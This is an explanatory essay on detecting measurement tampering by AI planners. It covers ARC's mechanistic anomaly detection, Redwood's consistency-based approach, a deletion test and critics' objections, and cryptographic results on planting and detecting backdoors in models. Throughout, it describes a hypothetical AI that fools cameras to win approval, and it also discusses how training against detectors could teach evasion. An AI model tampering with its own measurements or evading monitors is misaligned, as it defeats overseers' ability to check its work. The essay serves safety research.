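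The formula assumes a planner that draws candidate plans at random. A system that proposes sensible plans would raise both $s$ and $t$, as Christiano expects of any system whose actions are coherent, and the result would depend on which rises more. If nearly all its proposals were variations on locking doors and watching the entrance, tampering might stay rare even for hard tasks. The arithmetic therefore doesn't estimate how often a real system would tamper, but it does show that a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

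### Why more examples might not cure it

The commenter's remedy is to train on caught cases. In the search for primes, someone would factor 561, label it "not prime" and add it to the training set. A model could memorise that label, but the next search with property $P$ would return 62,745, which is also a Carmichael number, and after someone caught that one, 656,601. *Testing If an Integer Is a Prime*, a textbook section on these tests, reports that there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers in general.

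To do more than memorise, the model needs a general procedure for telling primes from Carmichael numbers. Mathematicians have such procedures, so the two mechanisms in this example can in fact be told apart. Christiano uses the example to picture a world in which training finds the weak test and cannot find a stronger one. In that world, labels would specify which numbers people want, but the model still could not compute the answer for a new number.

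ARC argues that most approaches to alignment, including its own, would fail if no efficient procedure could tell whether a predictor approved a plan because of tampering. Proposals for eliciting latent knowledge try to set up training so that honest answers score well, but training cannot produce honest answers if the network has no way to compute them. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has the same difficulty. In that case, however well researchers understood the predictor's calculation, they could not tell whether tampering was the reason for its approval.

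Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, would not help if the best way to plan relied on an opaque predictor of this kind. Christiano adds that debate might then fail by producing less capable systems, without any tampering. He is more hopeful about recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems, but only if people and their assistants can protect the sensors from a planner that has the opaque predictor. Even in fairly pessimistic scenarios, he thinks developers might manage these problems for a long time, possibly until AI systems far exceed human ability.

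This explains why Christiano treats the failure as an alignment problem even though the AI system lacks information. A capability gap normally closes as developers improve the system, but here some improvements make the outcome worse. In the task with one honest solution in 100 million candidates, a planner that gives up after 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding a tampering plan, and will usually report that it has no solution. A planner that can make ten million attempts will almost always find a plan that looks good, and 99% of the time that plan will tamper with the cameras.

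### The dispute over "knowledge"

The commenter's label still has some merit. Christiano concedes that, in a sense, such a predictor doesn't know whether there are really smiling humans or corrupted sensors, and couldn't answer the question honestly even if it wanted to. It also lacks this knowledge by ARC's working criterion, just as the Fermat test has no feature that tracks whether 561 has factors. An overseer would find no latent knowledge to elicit. Christiano accepts that some people would therefore say this is not an alignment failure, or at least not a failure of eliciting latent knowledge, depending on how they define "knowledge" and "intent".

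If knowledge were clearly defined, he could imagine drawing a bright line that excludes such cases. He compares them to an AI that starts a nuclear war in the same way a similarly competent human would, which he would not count as an alignment failure. But he thinks the concept of knowledge is currently far too vague for this. In ARC's post he warns that relying on it makes it easy to end up "sweeping all failures into the gaps that we don't understand". The result would still be a competent AI whose creative plans disempower people, and he thinks developers should try to avoid that "whatever you call it".

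This is a good argument against dismissing the failure because it is a "capability" problem. It is a weaker argument for grouping the failure with other alignment problems, because an engineer could call it a capability problem, agree that it might be catastrophic, and work on it just as hard. The commenter did propose a remedy, and the disagreement that matters is over whether it would work.

Another commenter on the post asked why a human could distinguish good behaviour from bad if the AI cannot do so even in principle. If the human can't either, the commenter argued, the request might make no sense, and developers should plan for what an AI ought to do when people ask for something incoherent. One possible answer is that a distinction can be clear and still be very hard to check in advance. "Find me a prime" is a coherent request, and anyone can verify that 561 is not prime once someone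 supplies the factors $3 \times 11 \times 17$. Similarly, a guard may be able to tell glass from diamond by opening the vault, even if nobody could have told from the plan.

### Whether such a predictor is possible

The first commenter also doubted that anything like the Fermat test could predict the real world. Christiano had compared the opaque predictor to an obfuscated physics simulation, which gives the right answers through steps that nobody can read. The commenter thought the predictor would have to be stranger than that, because a physics simulation works through a chain of causes, and an overseer with sufficiently advanced interpretability tools should be able to detect the bad behaviour in it. To forecast the glass copy, for example, a simulation would at some point have to move the diamond off the pedestal, which would change whatever stores the diamond's position.

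The Fermat test avoids this because it never interacts with a number in a way that would reveal its factors. The commenter imagined that an equivalent predictor would be a complicated mix of specialised heuristics and physical models that detected many other kinds of tampering but treated this one exactly as if no tampering had occurred. That seemed impossible to the commenter for any complex real-life situation, and they suggested that someone might even prove it by showing that every sufficiently capable model of the world has distinguishable states for "interference" and "no interference".

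Christiano agreed that this would be a really bizarre sort of model and said it should be possible to rule it out one way or the other. If it isn't, he added, that suggests a different source of misalignment from the kind he normally worries about. ARC had already called the situation extremely weird in its post, because the AI would have only a tenuous grip on a concept such as "human faces".

The commenter's doubt is most convincing for a predictor that must forecast many different things. If it must also predict the load on the robotic arm and the weight on the pedestal, tracking the diamond is an efficient way to get all of them right. The doubt is less convincing for a predictor that forecasts only images, since training then rewards any shortcut from actions to images. The proof the commenter hoped for would show that the predictor's internal states differ when someone tampers with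 the sensors, but that might not be enough, because an overseer would also need a practical way to read the difference.

### What is verbal and what is factual

By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on more than their labels suggest. Neither expects an AI system to exploit an effect it cannot predict. Both accept that the system needs some way to tell tampering from success, and both find a predictor that lacks one very strange. Whether Christiano's case is an alignment failure depends on the definition, and no experiment could settle which definition is right. The case clearly qualifies if the AI only has to competently bring about something its developers did not want, but not if it has to know what it is doing.

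Calling the failure a capability problem is a factual claim if it implies that routine work will fix it. That claim depends on whether a predictor good enough to plan with can forecast a successful tampering method without any internal sign that distinguishes it from real success at the task. If it can, the next question is whether training on caught examples would produce a discriminator that also works on new methods or one that only recognizes known ones. The danger in practice also depends on how hard tampering is compared with the tasks people actually set. A developer could investigate all of this without first deciding what it means for an AI to know something.

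## The view that tampering can be recognised by how it produces the readings

Someone who knows how an undisturbed vault produces pictures of a diamond might notice that new pictures were produced differently, even if they had never seen a glass copy. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to automate this. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, asks whether people can detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. If they can, an overseer doesn't need examples of tampering that has been caught, and how far training on such examples would generalise matters much less.

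### Explaining the normal case

The Alignment Research Center's proposal starts from clean data, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there every time. A good predictor forecasts a very specific pattern in these cases. Cameras at different angles show views that fit together, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from one frame to the next. The method then has two steps:

1. Find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts this pattern on the clean data.
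2. When the predictor forecasts the same pattern for a new plan, check whether that explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

ARC uses "explanation" narrowly, to mean an account in terms of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs. The account would trace which internal quantities depend on which others, and how they combine to give the pattern. It would fall short of a proof, and people might not be able to read it. It does not help to say that the predictor forecasts a steady diamond because training rewarded it for matching reality. This is true, but it applies equally well to any accurate forecast, including a forecast of looped video.

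Suppose the explanation is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame resembles the last. This explanation fails if a robber swaps in a copy between frames, since the pictures then match only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way. Looped video breaks a different part of the explanation, because the cameras no longer record light from the pedestal. Christiano argues that even a replica correct to the last atom would fail the check. Normally the arrangement persists because small disturbances can't shift it, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. He suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

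Recognising tampering by how it produces the readings is different from looking for unfamiliar inputs, because a model may process a strange input in the usual way and an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. Eric Neyman, in *Heuristic Arguments*, also distinguishes it from looking for outliers among the raw activations. Some directions in the activations influence the model's behaviour far more than others, and the feature that reveals tampering might be, for example, the product of three activations, which a linear method would miss. The plan is to find the features that causally explain the model's good performance on clean data and look for outliers among those.

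Zhang and colleagues proved that any guarantee needs an assumption. On this view, the assumption is that tampering by any method changes how the model arrives at a good-looking forecast.

### Deciding which reasons are normal

A realistic explanation would combine many reasons. ARC's simplest model treats them as separate, each with its own share of the good-looking cases. Here are some invented shares for the vault:

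| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of good-looking nights |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A lock stops the thief | 4.94% |
| A barking dog frightens the thief away | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% |

Tampering has a row even if no recorded night contains any, because the best explanation may still give it a small probability.

The detector doesn't know which row is the bad one. The owner knows only that the data are nearly clean, so that all bad reasons together account for at most some small share $\varepsilon$, say 0.1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the good-looking nights might therefore be the complete set of good reasons. ARC calls such a set "plausibly good". For a new case $x$, the detector uses whichever plausibly good set $S$ explains the case worst:

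$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{S}\ \big(\text{fraction of the good-looking forecast on } x \text{ that } S \text{ explains}\big).$$

If the diamond looks safe tonight because someone looped the cameras, the set without the last row still covers 99.99% of the data but does not explain tonight's readings, so the score is 0 and the detector flags the plan. If the diamond looks safe because a lock stopped the thief, every plausibly good set has to contain the lock, since dropping it would lose 4.94% of the data, so the score is 1 and the plan passes.

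The dog accounts for only 0.05% of the nights, so a plausibly good set can leave it out, and the detector raises a false alarm on a harmless night. More recorded nights with successful dogs would fix this, as would lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.02%. Missing real tampering is a worse error. If tampering had secretly caused 0.5% of the good-looking nights, no plausibly good set could leave it out, and the detector would accept it as another normal reason for a night to look good.

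The scheme also counts something as a reason only if it behaves like a term in a sum. If a set of reasons could include or exclude any single night, there would always be a set that left out the night under examination, and the detector would flag every night.

### Two traces of tampering

Redwood Research, the AI safety group that created the 2023 benchmark, came to a related hope by thinking about the sensors. In an appendix, Roger and colleagues name two structural differences between real and fake positives.

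Failed tampering can leave inconsistent readings. When a plan to lock the vault goes wrong, the diamond disappears and every camera shows an empty pedestal. When a plan to loop two cameras goes wrong, one camera may show a diamond while the other doesn't, or the footage may look fake. Successful tampering leaves no such trace, but a predictor that models the plan's effect on the cameras may still represent disagreement as a plausible result, and a probe might detect that. Roger and colleagues built their most promising approach on this idea, although they aren't sure that the relevant sense of "plausible" is fully coherent. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail.

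The other difference is why the sensors agree. Without tampering, they agree because they all depend on the same diamond. A forger has to create the agreement another way, such as by matching one fake video to another.

Detecting either difference requires more than one bit of data, since a single on-off sensor provides no other reading to compare with its own. One video camera may be enough, because its millions of pixels have to be consistent with each other.

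Roger and colleagues illustrate the point about agreement with an imaginary assistant called Rob the Robot, who understands exactly how the predictor works on trusted cases and knows nothing else. Rob can answer only formally precise questions, so the overseer can't ask where the diamond is. Instead, the overseer shows Rob the predictor's whole calculation for the first camera and asks Rob to deduce what the predictor will forecast for the other cameras.

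On a real positive, Rob recognises the part of the calculation that establishes there is a diamond, as in the trusted cases, and infers that the other cameras will probably show one too. On a fake positive, the calculation produces a picture of a diamond in an unfamiliar way, so Rob can't predict what the other cameras will show, and that inability is the warning sign of tampering. Rob stands for an algorithm that would have to do this automatically.

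The thought experiment assumes that the predictor first works out whether the diamond is there and then derives every reading from the answer, but a real predictor might not work this way. In software, for instance, it could forecast each test separately by looking for errors in the code that test runs, without judging whether the whole program is correct. The tests would then have no shared calculation for Rob to recognise, even in honest cases. Rob also can't help if the predictor uses different machinery for complicated plans than for simple ones.

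### Comparison with weak-to-strong generalisation

Developers hope a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will learn the task and not the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who used small language models as the supervisors, named this weak-to-strong generalisation. Greenblatt (2023), in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, argues that detecting tampering is an easier special case because the supervisor's measurements would be sufficient if nobody interfered with them, so the method doesn't also have to correct innocent mistakes.

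The special case also has more structure to exploit. Techniques for the general problem often assume that the strong model represents the truth more prominently or more consistently than it represents the supervisor's opinion. Greenblatt considers the reverse very likely for models pretrained on human writing, or trained to predict measurements that someone often tampers with. No technique reliably improved results in the OpenAI experiments either. In the special case, a technique can look for more specific signs, such as inconsistent failures and faked agreement. Greenblatt knows of no particular reason why these signs should disappear when a model represents its sensor predictions very prominently.

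Redwood admits that it has no definition of tampering precise enough to settle whether a dataset has the right structure. This is a serious gap, because supporters can blame any failed experiment on the dataset and critics can dismiss any success on the same grounds.

Commenters on the post were more worried about developers training against the detector. One argued that this teaches an AI system to avoid detection as well as to avoid tampering, and that a smart enough system will eventually learn to avoid detection instead of tampering. The same commenter pointed out that there is no clear line between some tampering and desired behaviour. For example, a system that learns from users' ratings can gradually move from pleasing them to manipulating them. The reply was that a detector based on the model's internals might become more powerful along with the model. That may be true for looped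 cameras, where the two mechanisms are very different, but it doesn't address the gradual cases.

### When an unusual reason is a good one

If the clean data contain no robbery attempts, the first clever defence against a robber will keep the diamond on camera for a new reason, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. ARC considers this a much more serious source of false alarms than the barking dog.

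Vaniver argued in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post that this is the typical case, giving the example of a new cancer drug, which can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if nobody has ever cured that cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for a new one.

ARC suggested that a detector could draw that distinction using a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. The camera and the plate normally agree because both respond to the diamond. A clever defence keeps the diamond in place, so both sensors still detect it, whereas a tamperer has to manipulate the camera and the plate separately. The detector should therefore examine why the two sensors agree, and not only why each indicates a diamond.

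In ARC's version, the detector considers explanations that account for nearly all the agreement between readings on the clean data and for each separate reading tonight, and picks the one that explains as little of tonight's agreement as possible. If the system defended the diamond, any such explanation has to include the defence. The defence works by keeping the diamond safe, and the diamond being safe already explains why the readings agree. If someone tampered, the explanation can attribute each reading to a separate act of tampering and treat the agreement as a coincidence, so the detector flags the plan. ARC put the idea aside until it knows more about how its explanations will work.

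### The deletion test

In a series of critical posts, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, later described a simpler way to use several sensors. ARC recommends these posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its agenda. His proposal relies on the fact that half-finished tampering usually gives an incoherent picture, while half-finished honest work only gives a worse result.

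Suppose a thief visits the vault tonight and two cameras watch the pedestal. An honest plan locks the door and lowers a steel shutter, and the thief can get past either barrier alone but not both. A tampering plan lets the thief take the diamond and loops the two cameras. The overseer deletes parts of each plan and asks the predictor what the cameras would then show:

| Actions kept | Honest plan: lock, shutter | Tampering plan: loop camera 1, loop camera 2 |
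|---|---|---|
| Both | Diamond / diamond | Diamond / diamond |
| Only the first | Empty / empty | Diamond / empty |
| Only the second | Empty / empty | Empty / diamond |
| Neither | Empty / empty | Empty / empty |

The complete plans give identical readings, but only the tampering plan ever makes the cameras disagree. In symbols, let $A$ be the set of actions in a plan, and let $m_i(B)$ be the forecast for camera $i$ if the system carries out only the actions in $B$. The test flags the plan if

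$$m_1(B) \neq m_2(B) \quad \text{for some } B \subseteq A.$$

The overseer does not have to wait for a real tampering attempt to fail, because it can use the predictor to simulate a failed one. The predictor must then be accurate about partial plans that no sensible planner would propose, and these may be very different from anything in its training data.

Whether deleting actions from a plan exposes tampering depends on the choice of sensors. If both cameras feed one recorder, a single action can corrupt both videos, and no deletion will make the videos disagree. The cameras also agree if one robotic arm removes the diamond and another sets down a glass copy. Without the second action both cameras show an empty pedestal, and without the first both show two stones. A pressure plate helps if glass and diamond differ in weight, because the plan then needs an extra action to correct the weight.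 Deleting that action makes the plate's reading inconsistent with the videos.

If the plan were in English, the overseer could cross out half the sentences, but ARC assumes an encoding that people can't read. Matolcsi expects that even fairly crude deletions would sometimes reveal tampering, and that adding noise to a model's activations, which some researchers call "getting the AI drunk", sometimes would too. He supports such experiments but doubts whether the test can become a dependable method and whether it has much to do with the rest of ARC's programme.

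### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi argues against the original method, without deletions, using the example of a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots the attackers down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Nothing like this happened in the clean data, and he finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defence and still exclude tampering. According to Matolcsi, his colleagues agreed that outlandish but harmless events would cause false alarms, and disagreed with him mainly about how often. He feared that even a slightly unusual drill would cause one. He also wondered whether the disagreement meant anything when nobody had an algorithm to argue about.

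ARC has a partial defence. An overseer can tolerate false alarms if each one only leads to closer inspection, and a system limited to familiar mechanisms could still use them to do superhuman work. But neither point helps when the overseer must approve a plan that uses an unfamiliar mechanism and that nobody can inspect.

The deletion test is meant to solve the nanobot problem, because half of an honest nanobot defence still gives a coherent picture. Matolcsi raises further objections to the test.

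The number of subsets doubles with every action, so a plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion. Matolcsi doesn't worry much about this, because an efficient search might find the subsets that reveal tampering, and simple examples support him. If there are two cameras and looping each takes one action, deleting a random half of the plan will leave exactly one camera looped about half the time, so ten such deletions would all miss the tampering only about once in a thousand tries. If looping each camera takes 20 steps, all of them necessary, deleting a random half will almost never leave one loop intact, but deleting a single step will break one loop and spare the other. Single deletions could fail too if the plan included backup steps, and pressure on the planner to pass the test would favour including them.

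Delegated tampering is harder to deal with. The system might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Deleting half of the hiring process probably means that nobody gets hired, and then all the cameras show the theft. As Matolcsi understands ARC's answer, the test would delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works instead of parts of the plan. That explanation would state separately that the hired people tamper with camera 1 and that they tamper with camera 2, and deleting either statement would make the combined picture from the cameras incoherent.

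He never managed to understand how this would work. An honest plan also depends on facts such as constant gravity, and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay coherent without them. Explanations that involve other agents also tend to refer to those agents' goals. People expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, without knowing where the food comes from. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains guarding the vault and tampering with it equally well. The detector would have to reject explanations based on goals for the AI system while accepting them for nearly all other agents.

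The last objection is that the test can flag an honest plan when a thief does the tampering. For example, a thief might try to steal the diamond and loop both cameras, while the AI system plans to lock the door and protect each camera. If the lock and the protection of camera 1 are deleted from the plan, the thief takes the diamond and loops camera 1, but camera 2 shows an empty pedestal. The readings conflict, so the test flags the plan even though it is honest. The approach of Roger and colleagues has the same difficulty with outsiders. ARC acknowledges the weakness and, according to Matolcsi, has no proposed solution.

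### Whether there is a definite claim to test

Ramana Kumar, another commenter on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post, called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the normal explanation for its forecast still applies. Kumar argued that if the predictor knows this, the normal explanation is already ruled out, so no such case can exist and ARC would have solved the problem by redefining "knows".

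Christiano replied that critics could avoid the word and look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, although no explanation distinguishes that plan from the normal case. He couldn't construct such a model and suspected that nobody could. ARC treats as a separate open question whether an efficient procedure can always distinguish two mechanisms. Christiano also pointed to tests that would become possible once the method existed, such as detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone trains into a model to make it misbehave. A defender would commit to a detection method before an attacker chose the backdoor, and the method would have to recognise the trigger when it appeared.

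This is a fair answer to the objection that nothing could count against the idea, but it depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC didn't have. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three parts: defining explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether an explanation accounts for a particular case. ARC expected significant progress within six months and considered finding explanations the main technical risk.

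Matolcsi's account shows why explanations are so hard to find. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world, and no deeper reason exists inside the network. A search for explanations has to accept this as a brute fact, but it must not accept "the model behaves well in tests" as one, because a model might behave well only to deceive its developers. The search also has to avoid discovering too much. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't connect the two, the search could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. ARC later responded that its plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to need a rule for dividing the budget in this way. Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero.

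ARC also considered an easier problem in which "anomaly" has a clear meaning. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one solve the same tasks, and an anomaly occurs when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to detect these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even here. He compares a strong chess network with a search through all possible moves. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

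By 2026 ARC had shifted its emphasis away from mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC who speaks only for himself lists it as an optional ingredient of the programme. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how the method would work, and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models perform well at all.

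ARC works mainly on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its output. For one simple type of network, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does, averaged over possible settings of the weights. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is low enough. The researcher still thinks anomaly detection would be valuable if it worked, because it might distinguish a world that is as good as it looks from one that only looks good because someone hacked the cameras.

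Others are still pursuing the idea. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director plans to spend six months working on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment. *MAD Agenda*, by a researcher outside ARC, proposes mathematical conjectures and argues that proving or refuting them would be progress. For now, though, the theory gives no reason to be confident that a detector will recognise a new method of tampering, so any such confidence has to come from experiments with cruder techniques.

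### The data that the approach needs

An overseer who uses mechanistic anomaly detection needs no labelled examples of tampering, but the predictor must have learned enough to work out what the tampering does. Etheric interference, for instance, would still go unnoticed if the predictor could not work out its effects. The overseer therefore needs both clean data for the detector and a predictor with much broader training.

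The clean data must also contain very little tampering. If a guard opens the vault after 3,000 randomly chosen nights and finds no tampering, the owner can be about 95% confident that tampering affects fewer than one night in a thousand. Reducing that limit to one in a million would take about three million inspections. A low limit lets the detector accept rare honest reasons, such as the barking dog, without also accepting tampering.

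The broader the data, the harder it is to keep clean. The detector needs examples of many honest ways to protect the diamond, including complicated ones, but people find complicated plans the hardest to verify. If people could check enough of them through effort alone, the clean data might cover so many situations that the owner could reject everything unfamiliar without losing much. Matolcsi doubts that a dataset can be diverse enough for this and still contain no misbehaviour by the AI system.

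Redwood's approach and the deletion test also need several sensors, or one very detailed sensor, with readings whose agreement normally depends on the outcome people care about. Cameras and a pressure plate work well for a diamond. One critic of Redwood's work doubts that anyone can build such robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do.

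## Whether an AI can predict tampering that it cannot tell from success

An overseer can recognise tampering by its mechanism only if tampering produces good readings in a different way from success and there is a practical procedure for telling the two ways apart. Whether such a procedure always exists is a mathematical question about programs. If it doesn't, a predictor could correctly forecast that a plan will make the cameras show a diamond, while nobody, including the AI system, could work out whether the diamond would be there.

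### The distinguishability conjecture

ARC's "plan A" is the conjecture that an efficient procedure can distinguish any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. Let $f(x) = 1$ mean that the predictor's forecast for plan $x$ looks good, and suppose either a safe diamond or corrupted cameras can cause this. If the conjecture is true, some efficient discriminator $D_f$ identifies which one is the cause for each such $x$.

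In the original post, Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason to believe the conjecture is that it seems odd for a program to have hidden structure that affects its output but that nobody can detect. Christiano also knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient discriminator.

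Christiano gave neither point much weight. Some familiar calculations respond to structure without making it explicit. For example, calculating a determinant can show that every worker in a group can be given a different job that they can do, without producing such an assignment. The conjecture would also cover every possible program, and he thinks a claim that broad is probably false. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely, so a supporter can adjust the definition to exclude an awkward case.

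### Existence and discovery

It is easy to confuse two claims:

1. **Existence:** for every predictor $f$ with distinct mechanisms, there is an efficient discriminator $D_f$.
2. **Discovery:** there is an efficient method that produces $D_f$ from $f$ without labelled examples of tampering.

The three views of novel tampering depend on different answers. If no discriminator exists, Christiano's worst case can occur, and labelling caught examples won't prevent it. If one exists but nobody can derive it from $f$, labelled examples might supply what is missing, as the capability view suggests. If one exists and can be derived from $f$, an overseer could detect new methods of tampering without any examples, as supporters of mechanistic anomaly detection hope.

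### A stronger test for primes

Prime numbers show how far apart the two claims can be. Carmichael numbers fool the Fermat test, but the Miller–Rabin test exposes them with little extra work. For an odd number $n$ and a base $a$, the steps are:

1. Halve $n - 1$ until the result is an odd number $d$. For 561, this gives 560, 280, 140, 70 and 35, so $d = 35$.
2. Compute the remainder of $a^d$ on division by $n$, then square it repeatedly until the exponent is back to $n - 1$.
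3. Look at the number just before the first 1. If $n$ is prime, this must be $n - 1$, which is equivalent to $-1$. (A prime can also produce a sequence that starts with 1.) Any other result proves that $n$ is composite.

With base 2, the powers for 561 are

$$2^{35} \equiv 263, \quad 2^{70} \equiv 166, \quad 2^{140} \equiv 67, \quad 2^{280} \equiv 1 \pmod{561}.$$

So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, other than 1 and $-1$. A prime $p$ has no such roots. If $b^2$ is 1 modulo $p$, then $p$ divides $(b-1)(b+1)$, so it must divide one of the two factors, and $b$ is 1 or $-1$ modulo $p$. A square root of 1 modulo 561 can be either 1 or $-1$ modulo each of the prime factors 3, 11 and 17, which gives eight roots. The number 67 is 1 modulo 3 and 11, and $-1$ modulo 17. Base 2 is one of 550 bases, out of 560 possible, that show 561 is composite.

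Christiano's hardest example therefore has an efficient discriminator. Mathematicians didn't need a list of labelled Carmichael numbers to devise it, because it follows from a fact about square roots.

### Why the weak test doesn't lead to the strong one

The Miller–Rabin test resembles the Fermat test, but ARC knows of no obvious way to turn one into the other automatically. A computer that calculates $2^{561}$ by the usual method of repeated squaring gets the remainders 263, 166, 67 and 1 along the way. These intermediate steps contain evidence that 561 is not prime, but the Fermat test checks only the final remainder. To use that evidence, a program would need a rule for which step to examine and which remainders are possible there if the number is prime.

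A detector that had recorded these steps for thousands of primes could in principle find that the first 1 always follows $n - 1$ unless the sequence starts with 1, and flag 561 for breaking the pattern. Mechanistic anomaly detection would work this way. But the detector would have to pick out this regularity from a vast number of others, and a neural network's steps aren't labeled.

Christiano would like a recipe for the stronger test that is shorter than the description of the Fermat test itself, such as an instruction to randomise certain parts of it. Training could then plausibly find the stronger test about as easily as the weak one. He considers this most plausible for another test, a randomised version of AKS, which introduces a variable $X$ and checks whether

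$$(a + X)^n \equiv a + X^n \pmod n.$$

Setting $X = 0$ gives the Fermat test. With $X$ included, 561 fails because the coefficient of $X^3$ on the left is not a multiple of 561 when $a = 1$. Expanding the left side in full would take far too long for a large number, so the test treats $X^r$ as 1 for some small $r$, which leaves only $r$ terms.

Even a short recipe wouldn't be decisive, because training might still find one test more easily than the other. History also suggests the step is hard. Christiano points out that people had the Fermat test for many years before they found robust tests in the 1970s. An automatic method would have to make that discovery without any facts about numbers, which he calls a tall order.

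### Catching a backdoor when it is used

Cryptography provides evidence about discovery. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game between an attacker, who hides a backdoor in a program, and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger, $x^*$.
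3. The attacker builds a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, but does differ on $x^*$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which. The defender can read all of the function's code.

In terms of the vault, the trigger corresponds to a plan that the predictor wrongly approves. If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

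$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the attacker may use, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible the set is. It is the size of the largest group of inputs to which the functions can give every possible pattern of answers. If the backdoor affects few enough inputs for a set this flexible, the defender almost always wins. The defender learns replacement functions from samples of the suspect function's answers, lets them vote on the input, and compares the vote with the suspect function's answer.

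A defender can sometimes win quickly by examining the mechanism alone. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, each question concerns one bit, and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. The attacker may alter the tree, but the new tree may change at most one answer in a trillion. A leaf that is $d$ questions deep answers for a share $1/2^d$ of inputs. The new tree changes the answer for every input that reaches the same old leaf and the same new leaf as the trigger, so the depths of these two leaves must add up to at least 40. At least one of them must therefore be 20 or more questions deep, and a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can flag any input that takes 20 or more questions and will rarely be wrong.

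This detector needs no examples of the backdoor and never runs the tree on another input, so it is a small, proven case of what supporters of mechanistic anomaly detection want. The method is hard to extend. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor that only one input triggers. On random inputs, each possible combination of signals occurs at every logic gate at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for unusual combinations finds none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form does reveal a part that almost never turns on.

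### What obfuscation rules out

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for general programs, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a program so that, given two equally long programs with identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one was rewritten. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 based on well-studied assumptions.

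The attacker starts with a function whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key, and obfuscates it. Once the trigger is known, the attacker makes a modified key that works on every other input, writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the program, and obfuscates the result. If the attacker wrote in the correct answer instead, the program would behave like the original, so the obfuscation would hide the switch to the modified key. Writing in the wrong answer doesn't help the defender, because both answers look equally likely without the original key.

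With 100-bit inputs, the two functions differ on about one input in $10^{30}$. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, so the code contains enough information to detect the trigger, and defenders lack only the time to extract it.

Each backdoored function still has a trivial discriminator, which checks whether the input is $x^*$. The theorem shows only that a discriminator can be hard to find, because no efficient method can discriminate for every program given only the program, the input and samples of the program's answers.

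### Backdoors planted during training

A dishonest company that trains models for others could also plant a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays such a company to build a loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested.

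"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two kinds of construction. The first can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. Someone who can only submit inputs and observe the answers can't efficiently find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't apply if they can read the classifier's code.

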